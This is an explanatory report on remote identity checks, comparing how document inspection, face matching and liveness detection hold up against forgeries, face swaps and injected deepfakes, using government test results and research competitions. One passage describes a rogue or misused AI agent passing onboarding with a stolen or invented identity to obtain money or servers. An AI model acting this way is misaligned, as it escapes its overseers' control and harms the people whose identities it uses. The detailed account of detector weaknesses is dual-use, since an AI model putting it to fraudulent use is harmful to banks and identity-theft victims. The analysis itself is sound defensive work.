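# How well identity verification systems hold up against AI-generated fraud

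## How does a remote identity check decide that a customer is real?

Know your customer (KYC) is the practice of establishing who a customer is before and while serving them. It is a duty for some businesses and voluntary for many others. Banks do it before they hold someone's money, and crypto exchanges do it before they let someone trade. Onboarding is the process of checking a new customer and opening their account. Its core is identity proofing, which means establishing that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant.

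Bank clerks used to check identity in person, with the customer and the documents in front of them. Today much of this checking happens through a phone. The applicant photographs a document, takes a selfie and types in some details, and software accepts or rejects the application, sometimes with help from a human reviewer. Everything the applicant submits is an image, a video or text, and generative AI can produce all three.

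### Where the duty comes from

The legal duty to check customers' identities grew out of laws against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. In the United States, these laws began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then required financial institutions to verify the identity of anyone opening an account. Regulators implemented this requirement through the Customer Identification Program, which institutions had to comply with from October 2003.

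Under the current rule in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must collect an individual customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number (a taxpayer number for a US person). It must then verify these details well enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. The bank may do so with documents, such as an unexpired driver's licence or passport. It may also use other methods, such as comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau's file, or combine the two.

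The rule does not mention selfies, face matching or liveness, so a bank that adds them is choosing one way of reaching a reasonable belief. The bank must have the four items before it opens the account, but it may finish verifying them within a reasonable time afterwards, as set out in its own procedures.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, warned banks in joint guidance with other agencies that an adequate identification program would not by itself meet their other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity.

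The European Union has similar requirements, and firms there must refuse a customer if they cannot complete the checks. On both sides of the Atlantic, the law now covers casinos, estate agents and cryptocurrency businesses as well as banks. Outside the regulated sectors, most online services can choose whether to check identity, including most cloud and AI companies.

### One applicant, from first screen to open account

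Someone who opens an account on a phone might prove their identity with a driving licence. Providers differ in how many steps they use for this check and in what order. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps in detail. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, but private firms can choose to follow it.

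The applicant first enters a name, a date of birth, an address and perhaps a government identifier. The software uses several details to single out one person among everyone the service might serve, because many people share a name but fewer also share a date of birth.

Next the app opens the camera and the applicant photographs the licence. The app does not accept a stored file, because someone could have edited it. Software reads the printed text and, if the document has a barcode or a machine-readable zone (the lines of coded characters on a passport's photo page), compares the coded data with the print. It also looks for signs of forgery. The UK government's guide *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, the predecessor of *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), lists what to compare with an official template: fonts and alignment, background printing, holograms, lamination,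 and whether anyone has replaced the photograph.

Some documents allow a much stronger test. A modern passport carries a chip whose contents the issuing government has digitally signed. If a phone can read the chip, the software can verify the signature, which becomes invalid if the signed data is changed. With a photograph of a plastic card, the software can check only the card's appearance.

The system then checks the details on the licence with an outside source, which may be the issuer, such as a state motor vehicle department, or an organisation such as a credit bureau whose data can be traced back to an issuer. Even a well-printed licence fails this check if no department issued it.

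The applicant then takes a selfie, and face comparison software scores how closely it resembles the photo on the document. Temoshok and colleagues require the software to wrongly match two different people in at most 1 comparison in 10,000, and to fail to match two images of the same person in at most 1 in 100.

A fraudster could pass the face match by holding up a photograph of the rightful owner, so the system also runs a liveness check, which tests whether the face on camera belongs to a real person present at that moment. The check may be passive, with software analysing the image for signs of a screen or a mask, or active, with instructions to move. ANSSI and BSI (2023), the French and German cybersecurity agencies, recommend random challenges during the video because unpredictable movements tend to expose glitches in manipulated footage.

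Meanwhile the system looks at things the applicant may never notice:

- whether the phone number moved to a new SIM card recently, and how long the phone or email account has existed
- whether the mailing address is a known virtual post box
- whether the same device has already applied under other names
- whether the connection comes through an internet address on a blocklist
- whether official records list the named person as dead

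The NIST standard requires the last two of these and recommends the rest. The system may also text the applicant a one-time code that expires after ten minutes, to confirm that they control the phone number.

These checks lead to a decision to accept the applicant, reject them or refer the case to a human. The firm should tell an applicant who fails little about why, because a fraudster using stolen data could correct the detail that did not match and try again. When an applicant passes, the provider sends a notice to an address or phone number it has validated, so that a victim of identity theft has a chance to object.

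### Three questions, and which component answers each

The steps are meant to establish whether the identity exists, whether the evidence for it is genuine, and whether the applicant is its owner. NIST's process roughly matches these three questions, which it calls resolution, validation and verification. In a paper on the European Union's planned digital identity wallet, ANSSI and BSI concentrate on the second and third. They ask for a live face, a genuine document in the applicant's possession, and a match between the two.

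| Component | Question it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with official or credit records | Does the identity exist? | Whether the applicant is that person |
| History of accounts and past dealings | Does the identity exist? | Whether the applicant built or borrowed that history |
| Document inspection | Is the evidence genuine? | Whether the person holding the document owns it |
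| Face comparison | Is the applicant the owner? | Whether the document is genuine and the face live |
| Liveness check | Is the applicant the owner? | Whose face it is |
| Code sent to a phone | Is the applicant the owner? | Whether the person with the phone is the person named |
| Device and network signals | None directly; they flag suspicious or repeated applications | All three |

One component of the check cannot substitute for another. If a fraudster presents a forged licence with their own photograph, the face comparison and liveness check will both correctly pass, and only the document inspection or the records can expose the fraud. If the fraudster uses a stolen passport, the document is authentic and the identity exists, so detection depends on the face comparison and liveness check. The UK guide warns that evidence of an identity does not prove that the identity belongs to the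 person claiming it. It has checkers score each part of the process separately and forbids adding the scores together.

Its scoring of past activity also shows how much each check relies on earlier checks by other organisations. A year of dealings with organisations that never verified the person earns 1 point out of 4. A year of dealings with a bank that verified the person under the UK's money laundering regulations earns all 4. This is sensible, but it means that a mistake can spread, because someone who opens a fraudulent account at one bank can use it as evidence at the next.

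### Counting the mistakes

Any of these components can wrongly accept a fraud or reject an honest person. The names of these two error rates depend on the component.

For document inspection, the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of forged documents that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines a separate pair of error rates for them. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks at the camera that the check classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it classifies as attackers.

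Suppose 200 people apply for accounts. 100 are genuine, and 100 are attackers who each submit a forged licence and either hold up a printed photo or wear a mask in front of the camera. To keep the counting simple, every applicant goes through both checks.

- The document inspection accepts 8 of the 100 forged licences, so the FAR is 8%. It rejects 5 of the 100 genuine ones, so the FRR is 5%.
- The liveness check takes 4 of the 100 attackers for live customers, which gives an average APCER of 4%. It takes 3 of the 100 genuine users for attackers, so the BPCER is 3%.

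Under the ISO/IEC definition, testers calculate APCER separately for each type of fake, whereas an average across types can hide a weakness to one of them. If 50 attackers used printed photos and 50 used masks, and the only 4 successes were masks, the average would be 4%, but the APCER would be 0% for photos and 8% for masks. An attacker who finds this out will use a mask. ISO/IEC also caution that a rate measured on one set of fakes may not apply to another set, or even to the same tests in another laboratory.

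Why not just tune the system until the errors disappear? Because the software produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a pass. Good forgeries score higher than some genuine licences, which may be scratched, worn or badly lit. Wherever the two groups overlap, every threshold gets somebody wrong. For the same 200 applicants, the document inspection might behave like this:

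| Score needed to pass | Forged licences accepted | Genuine licences rejected | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 20% | 1% |
| 60 | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 8% | 5% |
| 80 | 2 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 2% | 18% |

Raising the threshold makes a system reject more documents. Some of these are forged, which lowers the false acceptance rate (FAR), and some are genuine, which raises the false rejection rate (FRR). Liveness checks have the same trade-off between accepting attacks (measured by APCER) and rejecting genuine users (measured by BPCER). In a US government test that Biometric Update reported, the only document system that rejected fewer than 1% of genuine documents accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Better software can lower both error rates at once, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

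Using equal numbers of attackers and customers simplifies the arithmetic but misrepresents the trade-off. With 10,000 genuine applicants and the same 100 attackers, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 would stop 6 more forgeries but turn away 1,300 more genuine customers. A firm that earns money from new accounts therefore has a clear reason to keep the threshold at 60.

The NIST standard allows a document FAR and FRR of up to 10% each, so only the middle threshold in the invented example would comply. For attacks on the face, it requires that less than 7% of impostor attacks get through face matching and liveness detection together. These limits are far looser than the 1 in 10,000 figure for face comparison, but that figure measures only the chance that software confuses two people's faces. A low chance of confusion doesn't protect against someone who presents a copy of the right face.

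Several checks in a row stop more fraud than one. If the two checks in the example failed independently, an attacker with a forged licence and a fake face would get past both about 0.3% of the time (8% of 4%), but about 8% of genuine users would fail at least one. The failures are probably not independent, though, because a skilled attacker is likely to be good at beating both checks. And if the attacker uses a real stolen licence, the document inspection has no forgery to find.

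### Where fraud enters

Fraudsters can attack this process at four main points. They can forge or alter the document, or imitate the face. They can also bypass the camera by inserting images into the video channel, which carries pictures from the phone to the firm's servers. To get past the records check, they can use stolen personal data that match the records or create new entries that make a false person look established. AI can help with each of these, most visibly through deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or audio that imitate a real or invented person.

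A fraudster who uses a stolen identity poses as a real person. The records are accurate and the document may be genuine, so the check has to detect that the applicant is someone else. The victim may also notice the fraud and complain.

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details and matches no living person. There may be no face on file to compare with the applicant's and no single victim to report the fraud, so the check depends on establishing whether the identity exists.

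Attacks also differ in how false material gets into the system. In a presentation attack, someone shows something false, such as a photo, a screen or a mask, to a real camera that is working normally.

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images or video into the check in place of the camera's output. ANSSI and BSI note that attackers can do this with identity documents as well as faces. An attacker can also play a deepfake on a screen in front of the camera instead of injecting it. The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so a liveness check with an excellent APCER may still be weak against injected video.

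Identity checks matter to AI safety researchers because an AI agent that needs money or servers may have to open an account to get them. Onboarding is therefore a possible chokepoint, a required step where someone can stop the agent from obtaining a resource. The agent might be rogue, acting against the intentions of its developer and its operator, or misused, following a malicious person's instructions. Temoshok and colleagues define identity proofing for natural persons only, so an agent cannot enrol as itself under their standard. It would need a stolen or invented identity, a human willing to lend one, or a service that does not check identity.

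## Can software tell a forged identity document from a real one?

Genuine identity documents of one type look almost identical, which helps software spot a fake by comparing it with the expected design. Driving licences that a state issues in the same period, for example, share a layout, fonts and a background pattern. How well this works depends on how much of the document's detail the photograph captures, and on whether the forger's method leaves traces that the software can detect.

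### What a photograph shows and what it hides

Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, survey the research on forged identity documents. Besides comparing the layout, fonts, security features and barcode with what a genuine document should show, software looks for traces that the forger's method leaves in the image:

- a portrait or line of text whose fine camera noise differs from the rest of the image
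- moiré patterns, the wavy bands that appear when a camera photographs a screen
- the tiny dots that a printer lays down to imitate continuous colour

Signs of a screen or a printout matter because a fraudster may have only an image of a document. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) defines "document liveness" as the presence of the original physical document. A photograph of a genuine passport displayed on a tablet would not meet that definition, even if every printed detail were correct.

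An examiner holding the card can feel raised print, shine ultraviolet light on the inks and check what the card is made of. Software working from a phone photograph can do none of this. The photograph shows a hologram from only one angle, although holograms are meant to change as the card tilts. It may also lose microprinting, the tiny text that forgers find hard to copy, because phones blur and compress images.

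Vinogradov (2026) points out in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that nobody can reliably tell a real document from a fake one when the image quality falls below a certain level. Vinogradov also reports that Singapore's financial regulator suggests asking customers for a short video of the document as they tilt it.

Most recent detectors learn from example documents, which are scarce because privacy law restricts the sharing of real identity documents and recruiting volunteers is expensive. *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government study of remote identity checks that needed 3,991 participants to photograph their own documents and faces. Researchers therefore use mock-ups. Das and colleagues audited nine public datasets or dataset families and found only one with material from real identity documents, and that material consists of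 small anonymised patches from 30 people's Spanish cards. A detector trained on mock-ups may learn features specific to them and then misjudge real documents.

### The US government's test of commercial systems

The most informative public test of commercial document software is the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which used genuine government-issued documents. The US Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate ran it at the Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Remote Identity Validation Rally*, the directorate's partners were NIST, the Transportation Security Administration and the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations.

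Document validation had the worst results of RIVR's three tracks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The other two tracks were matching a selfie to a document and checking liveness.

Seven systems took part in the document track. The organisers published results under numbers instead of company names, but vendors could identify themselves afterwards, and those with good results tended to do so. The organisers measured FAR, FRR and the system error rate, which is how often a system fails to process a document at all. For each measure they set a "threshold", at which they would consider a system effective, and a stricter "goal". Microblink (2026), one of the participants, gives the threshold as 10% for all three measures, which matches the NIST limit for FAR and FRR.

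Five of the seven systems missed the FAR threshold and four missed the FRR threshold. Biometric Update and Microblink together give these results:

| System | Fakes accepted (FAR) | Genuine documents rejected (FRR) |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Second best at stopping fakes | just under 5.7% | missed the threshold |
| Best at accepting genuine documents | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Worst at accepting genuine documents | above 10% | above 97% |
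| Three others | all missed the threshold | one met it, two missed it |

The best system, which Microblink says was its own, accepted about 1 fake in 114 and was the only one to meet every threshold. The system that rejected the fewest genuine customers accepted about 1 fake in 7, so anyone with a handful of different forgeries would have had a good chance of getting one through.

The system that rejected over 97% of genuine documents accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a real document. Accepting one document in ten at random would have worked better. No bank could use a system like that, so the result may come from a poor fit between the software and the test images. But several other systems were also weak. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. That page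 is promotional, advertising a webinar by the winner, but the published figures make the claim plausible.

Accounts of the test's size conflict. Biometric Update mentions genuine documents from only two states, Maryland and California. Microblink's results announcement lists more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, along with thousands of fraudulent ones. Its webinar page gives 24 states, probably because it counts Washington DC as a state. Microblink's account is more likely to be right because it is more detailed and Microblink took part in the test, but only the test facility's own results would settle the matter.

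The test covered only US documents, so its results may not apply to a firm that accepts passports and identity cards from many countries.

It is also hard to know whether the technology is improving. Twelve systems entered the document track of RIVR's predecessor, but the department never released the detailed results.

The main limit of the evidence is that the fakes came from the Homeland Security Investigations laboratory. Each system's FAR is a single figure for the whole collection. RIVR therefore shows how well software handles fakes that a government forensic laboratory considered worth testing, photographed with ordinary smartphones. It doesn't measure how well software detects documents that an AI image model has made or altered.

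### Printouts, screens and pasted portraits

*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) describes an academic competition held at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics. Its hidden test set had 23,851 images of identity cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. Some were genuine, and the rest were printed copies, cards shown on screens, and composites in which someone had altered the card, for instance by replacing the portrait.

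Entrants competed in two tracks. In one, they trained their systems on 12,000 images of mock-up cards that the organisers supplied, and in the other they could use any data they had. The organisers compared systems by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of genuine cards rejected. They also measured the share of genuine cards each system rejected at thresholds that let through only 10%, 5% or 1% of attacks.

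| System | Equal error rate | Genuine cards rejected when 10% of attacks pass | When 5% pass | When 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entrant, 2024 | 21.87% | 46.06% | 65.82% | 90.70% |
| Best entrant, 2025, supplied mock-ups | 11.34% | 13.21% | 24.39% | 61.04% |
| Best entrant, 2025, any data | 6.36% | 2.56% | 9.08% | 23.04% |
| Organisers' own model, private data | 6.07% | 3.06% | 7.90% | 23.64% |

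The last column matters most to a bank under attack. Even the best entrant had to reject almost a quarter of genuine cards to let through only 1% of attacks. The best RIVR system did far better, but on different documents and fakes, so the two results can't be compared directly.

The large improvement between 2024 and 2025, measured on the same test set, is weaker evidence of progress in the technology than it appears. The organisers' own model, which reused the previous year's design and had more than 260,000 private training images, did about as well as the 2025 winner. The winner had a large private collection of real documents, which most entrants lacked.

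Which documents a system is trained on matters, as well as how many. One research team added real identity documents, mainly from Switzerland and its neighbours, to its training data. The resulting system had an equal error rate of 31.94% on the Latin American cards, compared with 14.12% for the version the team trained only on the supplied mock-ups.

Some of the more capable models also took one or two minutes to examine a single image, which is too slow for a customer waiting to open an account.

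*The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the synthetic-data track rejected an average of 27.82% of genuine documents, weighted towards the strictest settings, compared with 40.48% in 2025. The 2026 contest added passports, so some of the difference may not reflect progress.

The 2025 organisers left out purely digital attacks, so their results, like RIVR's, are of little use for judging how well software detects AI-generated documents. They do show that software still struggled with much older kinds of fraud.

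### Documents made or altered with AI

A forger can use an image model to change part of a genuine document, such as the portrait or a date, or to produce an entire document. Older detectors often rely on the sharp edges left by cutting and pasting. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) explains that AI editing can smooth these edges away, and notes that researchers have rarely tested detectors of AI-generated images on documents.

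Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, tested the first kind of forgery. To avoid tampering with legal documents, they designed 362 fictional identity cards in ten languages, printed them on plastic and photographed or scanned each one with three devices. This gave 1,086 genuine images. They then used AI to swap faces and rewrite text in the digital images, which simulates an injection attack. The test set had 300 genuine images and 1,085 altered ones.

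Researchers ran four existing detectors on a test set of genuine and forged identity cards. They had set each detector's threshold on separate images so that 10% of forgeries would pass. The best detector accepted 4% of the forgeries but rejected 47.7% of the genuine cards. It caught nearly all the rewritten text but accepted 28% of the cards on which only the face had been changed. Two of the other detectors rejected over 92% of genuine cards and did about as well as guessing overall.

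None of these detectors had trained on identity documents, so the test may understate what a specialised system can do. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that gave teams the fictional cards to train on. Das and colleagues report that 26 teams took part, and that the organisers also tested the teams' systems on a private set of 20,000 real documents. Training helped, but the team that did best on the fictional cards was not the one that did best on the real documents. No team could reliably locate carefully blended changes to small text fields, and a forger may need to change only one digit of an expiry date.

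Das and colleagues studied forgeries closer to the second kind. They reconstructed the layouts of real European and Indian documents, filled in new faces and text with generative editing, and printed 140 cards on plastic. They photographed the cards with four devices to produce 560 attack images, which they mixed with 136 images of genuine documents. They then tested nine publicly available models on this set, including specialised forgery detectors and general AI models that can read images.

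The models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries at the default settings. GPT-5 had the lowest equal error rate, at 13.77%. When the threshold was set to accept only 1% of forgeries, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents. Several specialised detectors did worse than the general models, apparently because they had learned to recognise the fakes in other datasets and gave low scores even to genuine cards.

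This was a small test, and the four photographs of each card are not independent. None of the nine models was a commercial identity verification product, and newer general models may do better. The results show that detectors anyone can download are not ready to be the only check when someone opens an account, but not how the best RIVR system would have done on the same 140 cards.

Vinogradov thinks the danger from AI-made documents may be overestimated. He asked a range of image models to create documents from scratch, place a document template in a realistic scene, replace portraits and add text. The results copied the layout and colours of a document well enough but had a flat digital look. The models smoothed out fine background patterns, garbled small text and failed to imitate the textures of engraving or ink. They often damaged parts of the document he had not asked them to change.

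He also examined samples from two underground sellers of fake document images. Both sellers seem to rely mainly on ready-made templates and ordinary image editing, and to use little or no AI.

Image models often garble non-Latin scripts when they forge documents. Das and colleagues found that in 200 attempts to rewrite text on cards, the models produced correct characters in 98% of English fields but only 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali ones. Software that checks whether the characters are valid could catch many such forgeries, at least until the models improve.

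Vinogradov's findings can be reconciled with the poor test results because he judged images as a document expert looking closely for flaws and did not measure how often software would notice them. A flaw that is obvious to him can still get past a detector trained on other fakes, or disappear when a phone compresses the picture. He accepts that poor image quality hides these details and that some services appear to check little beyond a document's general appearance. His evidence suggests that better software working from sharper images could catch many of today's AI forgeries, but the measured error rates show that publicly available detectors don't yet do so.

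### Do other signals make up for weak document checks?

Identity verification companies reasonably reply that their customers don't rely on a photograph alone. Microblink, for example, markets a product that combines documents, biometrics and payment cards with other signals. A forged licence that gets past the document software may still be rejected because the issuer has no record of it, or because someone has already used the same phone to apply under three other names.

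The logic is sound, and independent sources support the approach. Singapore's regulator advises firms to compare documents with trusted data sources and to analyse image metadata, the information a device stores about how and when it took a picture. Das and colleagues also argue against treating visual inspection alone as strong evidence of identity. But none of this shows how many forgeries the combination would stop. RIVR measured document validation separately from face matching and liveness, so its results neither confirm nor refute the vendors' claim about complete systems.

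Das and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues that gives some idea of what existing detectors miss outside the laboratory. Li's team grouped 20,448 images of Canadian identity documents by visual similarity and found 276 cases of physical forgery, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. The count includes only fraud that the new method found, so it doesn't show that detectors miss 80% of all forgeries. It does show that groups of similar forgeries can go unnoticed until someone compares applications with each other.

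Signals from the device can also miss a forgery. Xie and colleagues, citing a fraud survey by the identity company Onfido, note that an attacker can print a convincing card and photograph it in the firm's own app on a real phone. The metadata is then clean because the photograph is real. The hidden marks that some AI models add to their images don't solve this either. Das and colleagues warn that these marks can disappear when a file changes format, and that many systems ignore them.

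How much a records check helps depends on whether forgers invent the details on the card or copy a real person's. Suppose the document software accepts 13.8% of forgeries, and the records check catches every card with invented details but none with a real person's details. If 9 forgeries in 10 use invented details, about 1.4% of forgeries pass both checks. If every forger copies a real person's details, the figure stays at 13.8%.

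## Do face matching and liveness checks catch a false face?

When a forger copies a real person's details onto a document, those details match official records, so checking the applicant's face becomes the main remaining safeguard. The best face-matching software almost never confuses two strangers, but it offers little protection against a good deepfake of the document's owner. The liveness check has to catch the deepfake, and liveness products vary widely in quality.

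### How software compares two faces

A neural network turns each face image into a vector, which is a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. During training the network learns to give photographs of one person similar vectors, even if the lighting or expression differs, and to give different people dissimilar ones. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the research, describes a common way to compare them. The software computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

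cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The software reports a match if the result is above a threshold.

Real systems use long vectors, but two numbers per face are enough to show how matching works. Suppose the portrait on a licence becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the owner's selfie becomes (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger's selfie might become (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.6 to the portrait. With a threshold of 0.7, the owner passes and the stranger fails.

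The threshold depends on how many mistakes the firm will tolerate. Testers run the software on many pairs of face images of different people and find the score that only, say, 1 pair in 10,000 exceeds. The share of these pairs that the software wrongly matches is the false match rate, and the share of same-person pairs it fails to match is the false non-match rate.

RIVR, the US government test in which most document checkers did badly, had a separate track for face matching. Sixteen systems compared selfies from 1,632 volunteers with the portraits on genuine state-issued documents, using three models of smartphone. The face recognition company Paravision, which took part, lists the limits in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*:

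| Measure | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to process a selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Failure to process a document image | 5% | 1% |
| False non-match rate | 5% | 1% |
| False match rate | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The goals for the two matching errors are the same as the limits in the NIST standard. Ten of the 16 systems met every threshold and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems failed to match more than half of genuine users, and some had trouble cropping the portrait from the document image.

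Paravision's system made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons of different people, or about 1 in 300,000. But a fraudster can choose whose document to use. When the testers paired people of similar age, sex and race, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher, and only 7 of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports a tenfold difference in RIVR's predecessor.

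If a system normally makes 1 false match in 10,000, an elevenfold increase brings that to about 1 in 900. At that rate, someone with one stolen licence is still unlikely to pass, and would have a much better chance with a deepfake.

### Why a good deepfake matches

A face swap replaces the face in one image with another person's and keeps the original pose, expression and background. *FaceSwapGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the more advanced methods contain an identity encoder, a network that extracts features from the victim's photograph much as face-matching software does. These methods then generate a new face that preserves those features, so they are built to produce a high score on roughly the same measurement that the matching software makes.

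Wang and colleagues tested how often face-swapped images pass face matching, using photographs of 100 celebrities as the victims. With each of two swap methods, they put each victim's face into images of 10 other people, making 1,000 swapped images per method. Three commercial face-verification services matched between 91.6% and 99.9% of the swapped images to the victim.

Each service compared the swapped image with the photograph used to make it. That is easier than matching a face to a licence portrait taken years earlier, so the figures may be too high for deepfakes made from another picture. They are more relevant to stolen documents, because the thief already has the portrait that the software will compare with the deepfake.

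A stricter threshold is unlikely to help much, because a good face swap can score as high as a genuine selfie. Honest customers who have aged since their licence photo would be among the first to fail.

Wang and colleagues were testing a defence that changed the victim's photograph too slightly to notice, so that any swap made from it would carry the wrong identity. This cut the match rate on the commercial services to between 0% and 16.7%. *ID-Eraser* (2026) tested a similar idea on two commercial services. The average similarity between victim and swapped face fell from about 84 to 54 on one and from 76 to 36 on the other. Both defences require people to alter their photographs before posting them, so they don't protect someone whose ordinary photographs are already online or whose passport a thief has copied.

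### How a liveness check looks for a real person

Passive liveness software analyses an image or short video without requiring the user to do anything. It may look for the texture of paper, the pattern of a screen or the edge of a mask. To find a deepfake, it may look for seams where the false face meets the real head, or for unnaturally smooth skin.

Active liveness checks require a response. The app may ask the user to blink or turn their head, or flash light from the screen and check how the face reflects it. Neither a printed photograph nor a prerecorded video can follow an instruction chosen at random.

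Passive liveness software learns from existing fakes, and *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it can do worse on fakes made with new methods. Active checks take longer and prove less than they once did. A live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so when that person blinks, the false face blinks too. The paper cites research from 2022 that had already shown this against commercial liveness services. Face-swap methods and defences have both changed since then, so the 2022 findings are weak evidence of how today's products perform.

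### What RIVR found about liveness

RIVR's liveness track is the best public evidence on current products, at least for attacks made in front of a camera. It tested 6 active and 12 passive systems with 645 volunteers and the same three phone models. Paravision describes three classes of attack in *Only Passive System to Meet All DHS RIVR PAD Thresholds* (2026). Class A covered cheap fakes such as printouts and screen replays, Class B masks and cut-out photographs, and Class C fakes that needed specialised hardware or more money.

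Only one of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks that a system mistakes for genuine users. Eight met the 5% threshold for BPCER, the share of genuine users that a system mistakes for attackers. Most passive systems were therefore better at accepting genuine users than at detecting attacks. Of the six active systems, three met the APCER threshold and two the BPCER threshold.

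Biometric Update gives these error rates for the strongest systems, whose makers have all identified themselves:

| System | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users refused (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% |

Only the first two of the 18 systems met every threshold. Identy.io's was the only one to stop every attack, but it refused slightly too many genuine users. The company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives its BPCER as 3.4% on Android phones, so the 6% figure comes from iPhones.

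Paravision, whose passive system did best, says the next-best one had an APCER eight times as high, which would be about 14%, or 1 attack in 7 getting through.

Incode, another participant, explains that the APCER published by RIVR is the rate for the most successful type of fake in a system's worst class, not an average across all attacks. A system with a poor score may therefore be good at stopping most other fakes.

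Paravision presents its result as evidence that passive liveness can now match or beat active liveness. RIVR tested the two groups differently, so its results don't really settle that question. The passive systems judged images that the testers had already collected, while the active systems ran the whole capture process with people present. Identy.io's entry counted as active for this reason, but the company says it doesn't ask users for gestures, so prompts can't explain its perfect score against attacks.

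The speeds aren't comparable either, because Paravision's figure of 2.3 seconds covers only image processing, while the 23 seconds it cites for Idemia's system covers the entire transaction.

Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold, compared with one in twelve of the passive ones. Perhaps software gets more information when it controls the camera than when it receives a finished picture. This is only a reasonable guess, because the sample of active systems is small and some vendors were stronger than others to begin with.

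### Why a certified product can do worse in a harder test

For years, the usual evidence that a liveness product works has been a laboratory's confirmation that it passed a test based on ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard sets out how to test and report the results, but it doesn't set a pass mark or define levels of difficulty, as Paravision points out in a comparison of certification with RIVR. Laboratories have set these themselves, and the levels used by one of them, iBeta, have become a de facto standard.

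To pass at iBeta, a product must accept none of the attacks, though the limit on refusing genuine users is often 15%. The laboratory publishes only the names of products that pass, so a buyer can't see which ones barely passed. *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a Biometric Update post that iBeta sponsored, describes tests that get harder from Level 1 to Level 3, where testers can also use custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and arrange the lighting to suit the system they are attacking.

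Paravision's liveness software scored 0% on both error rates at Level 2, but later, in RIVR, it accepted 1.7% of attacks of the most successful type. Identy.io's software scored 0% on both at Levels 1 and 2. In RIVR it again stopped every attack but rejected up to 6% of genuine users.

These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different fakes, made and presented by different people. According to ISO/IEC, a tester who practises with one type of fake may find better materials or ways of presenting it. RIVR also included fakes from all three classes and published each system's worst result.

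The number of attempts also matters. Biometric Update's *ImageWare biometric presentation attack detection technology passes iBeta Level 1 testing* describes a 2020 test in which a product faced 180 attempts with each type of fake over eight hours and accepted none. If attempts are independent, a product that accepts 1% of fakes has about a 16% chance of accepting none of 180 (0.99^180), and one that accepts 1.7% has about a 5% chance. A clean result therefore rules out a high error rate for the particular fakes tested but can't establish that the rate is zero.

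According to the sponsored post, companies can also retry twice after failing in the preparatory phase and once after failing in the testing phase. Some companies will use the time to fix a real weakness, but a retry also gives a borderline product another chance to pass by luck, and the public list shows the pass without the earlier failures.

A certificate is still worth having. According to Identy.io's announcement, several systems in RIVR were vulnerable to Class A attacks, the simplest and cheapest kind. A buyer who insists on a pass at Level 1 or 2 has some protection against a product that accepts a printout as a live face. To choose between two products that have passed, the buyer needs measured error rates from a test that was hard for both.

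### What the error rates mean for a million applicants

Suppose one million people apply for accounts, 1% of them are attackers using a false face, and each applicant gets one attempt. The liveness check has the same error rates as Idemia's system in RIVR, an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%.

| | Number | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 330 | 9,670 |
| Genuine users | 990,000 | 942,480 | 47,520 |
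| Total | 1,000,000 | 942,810 | 57,190 |

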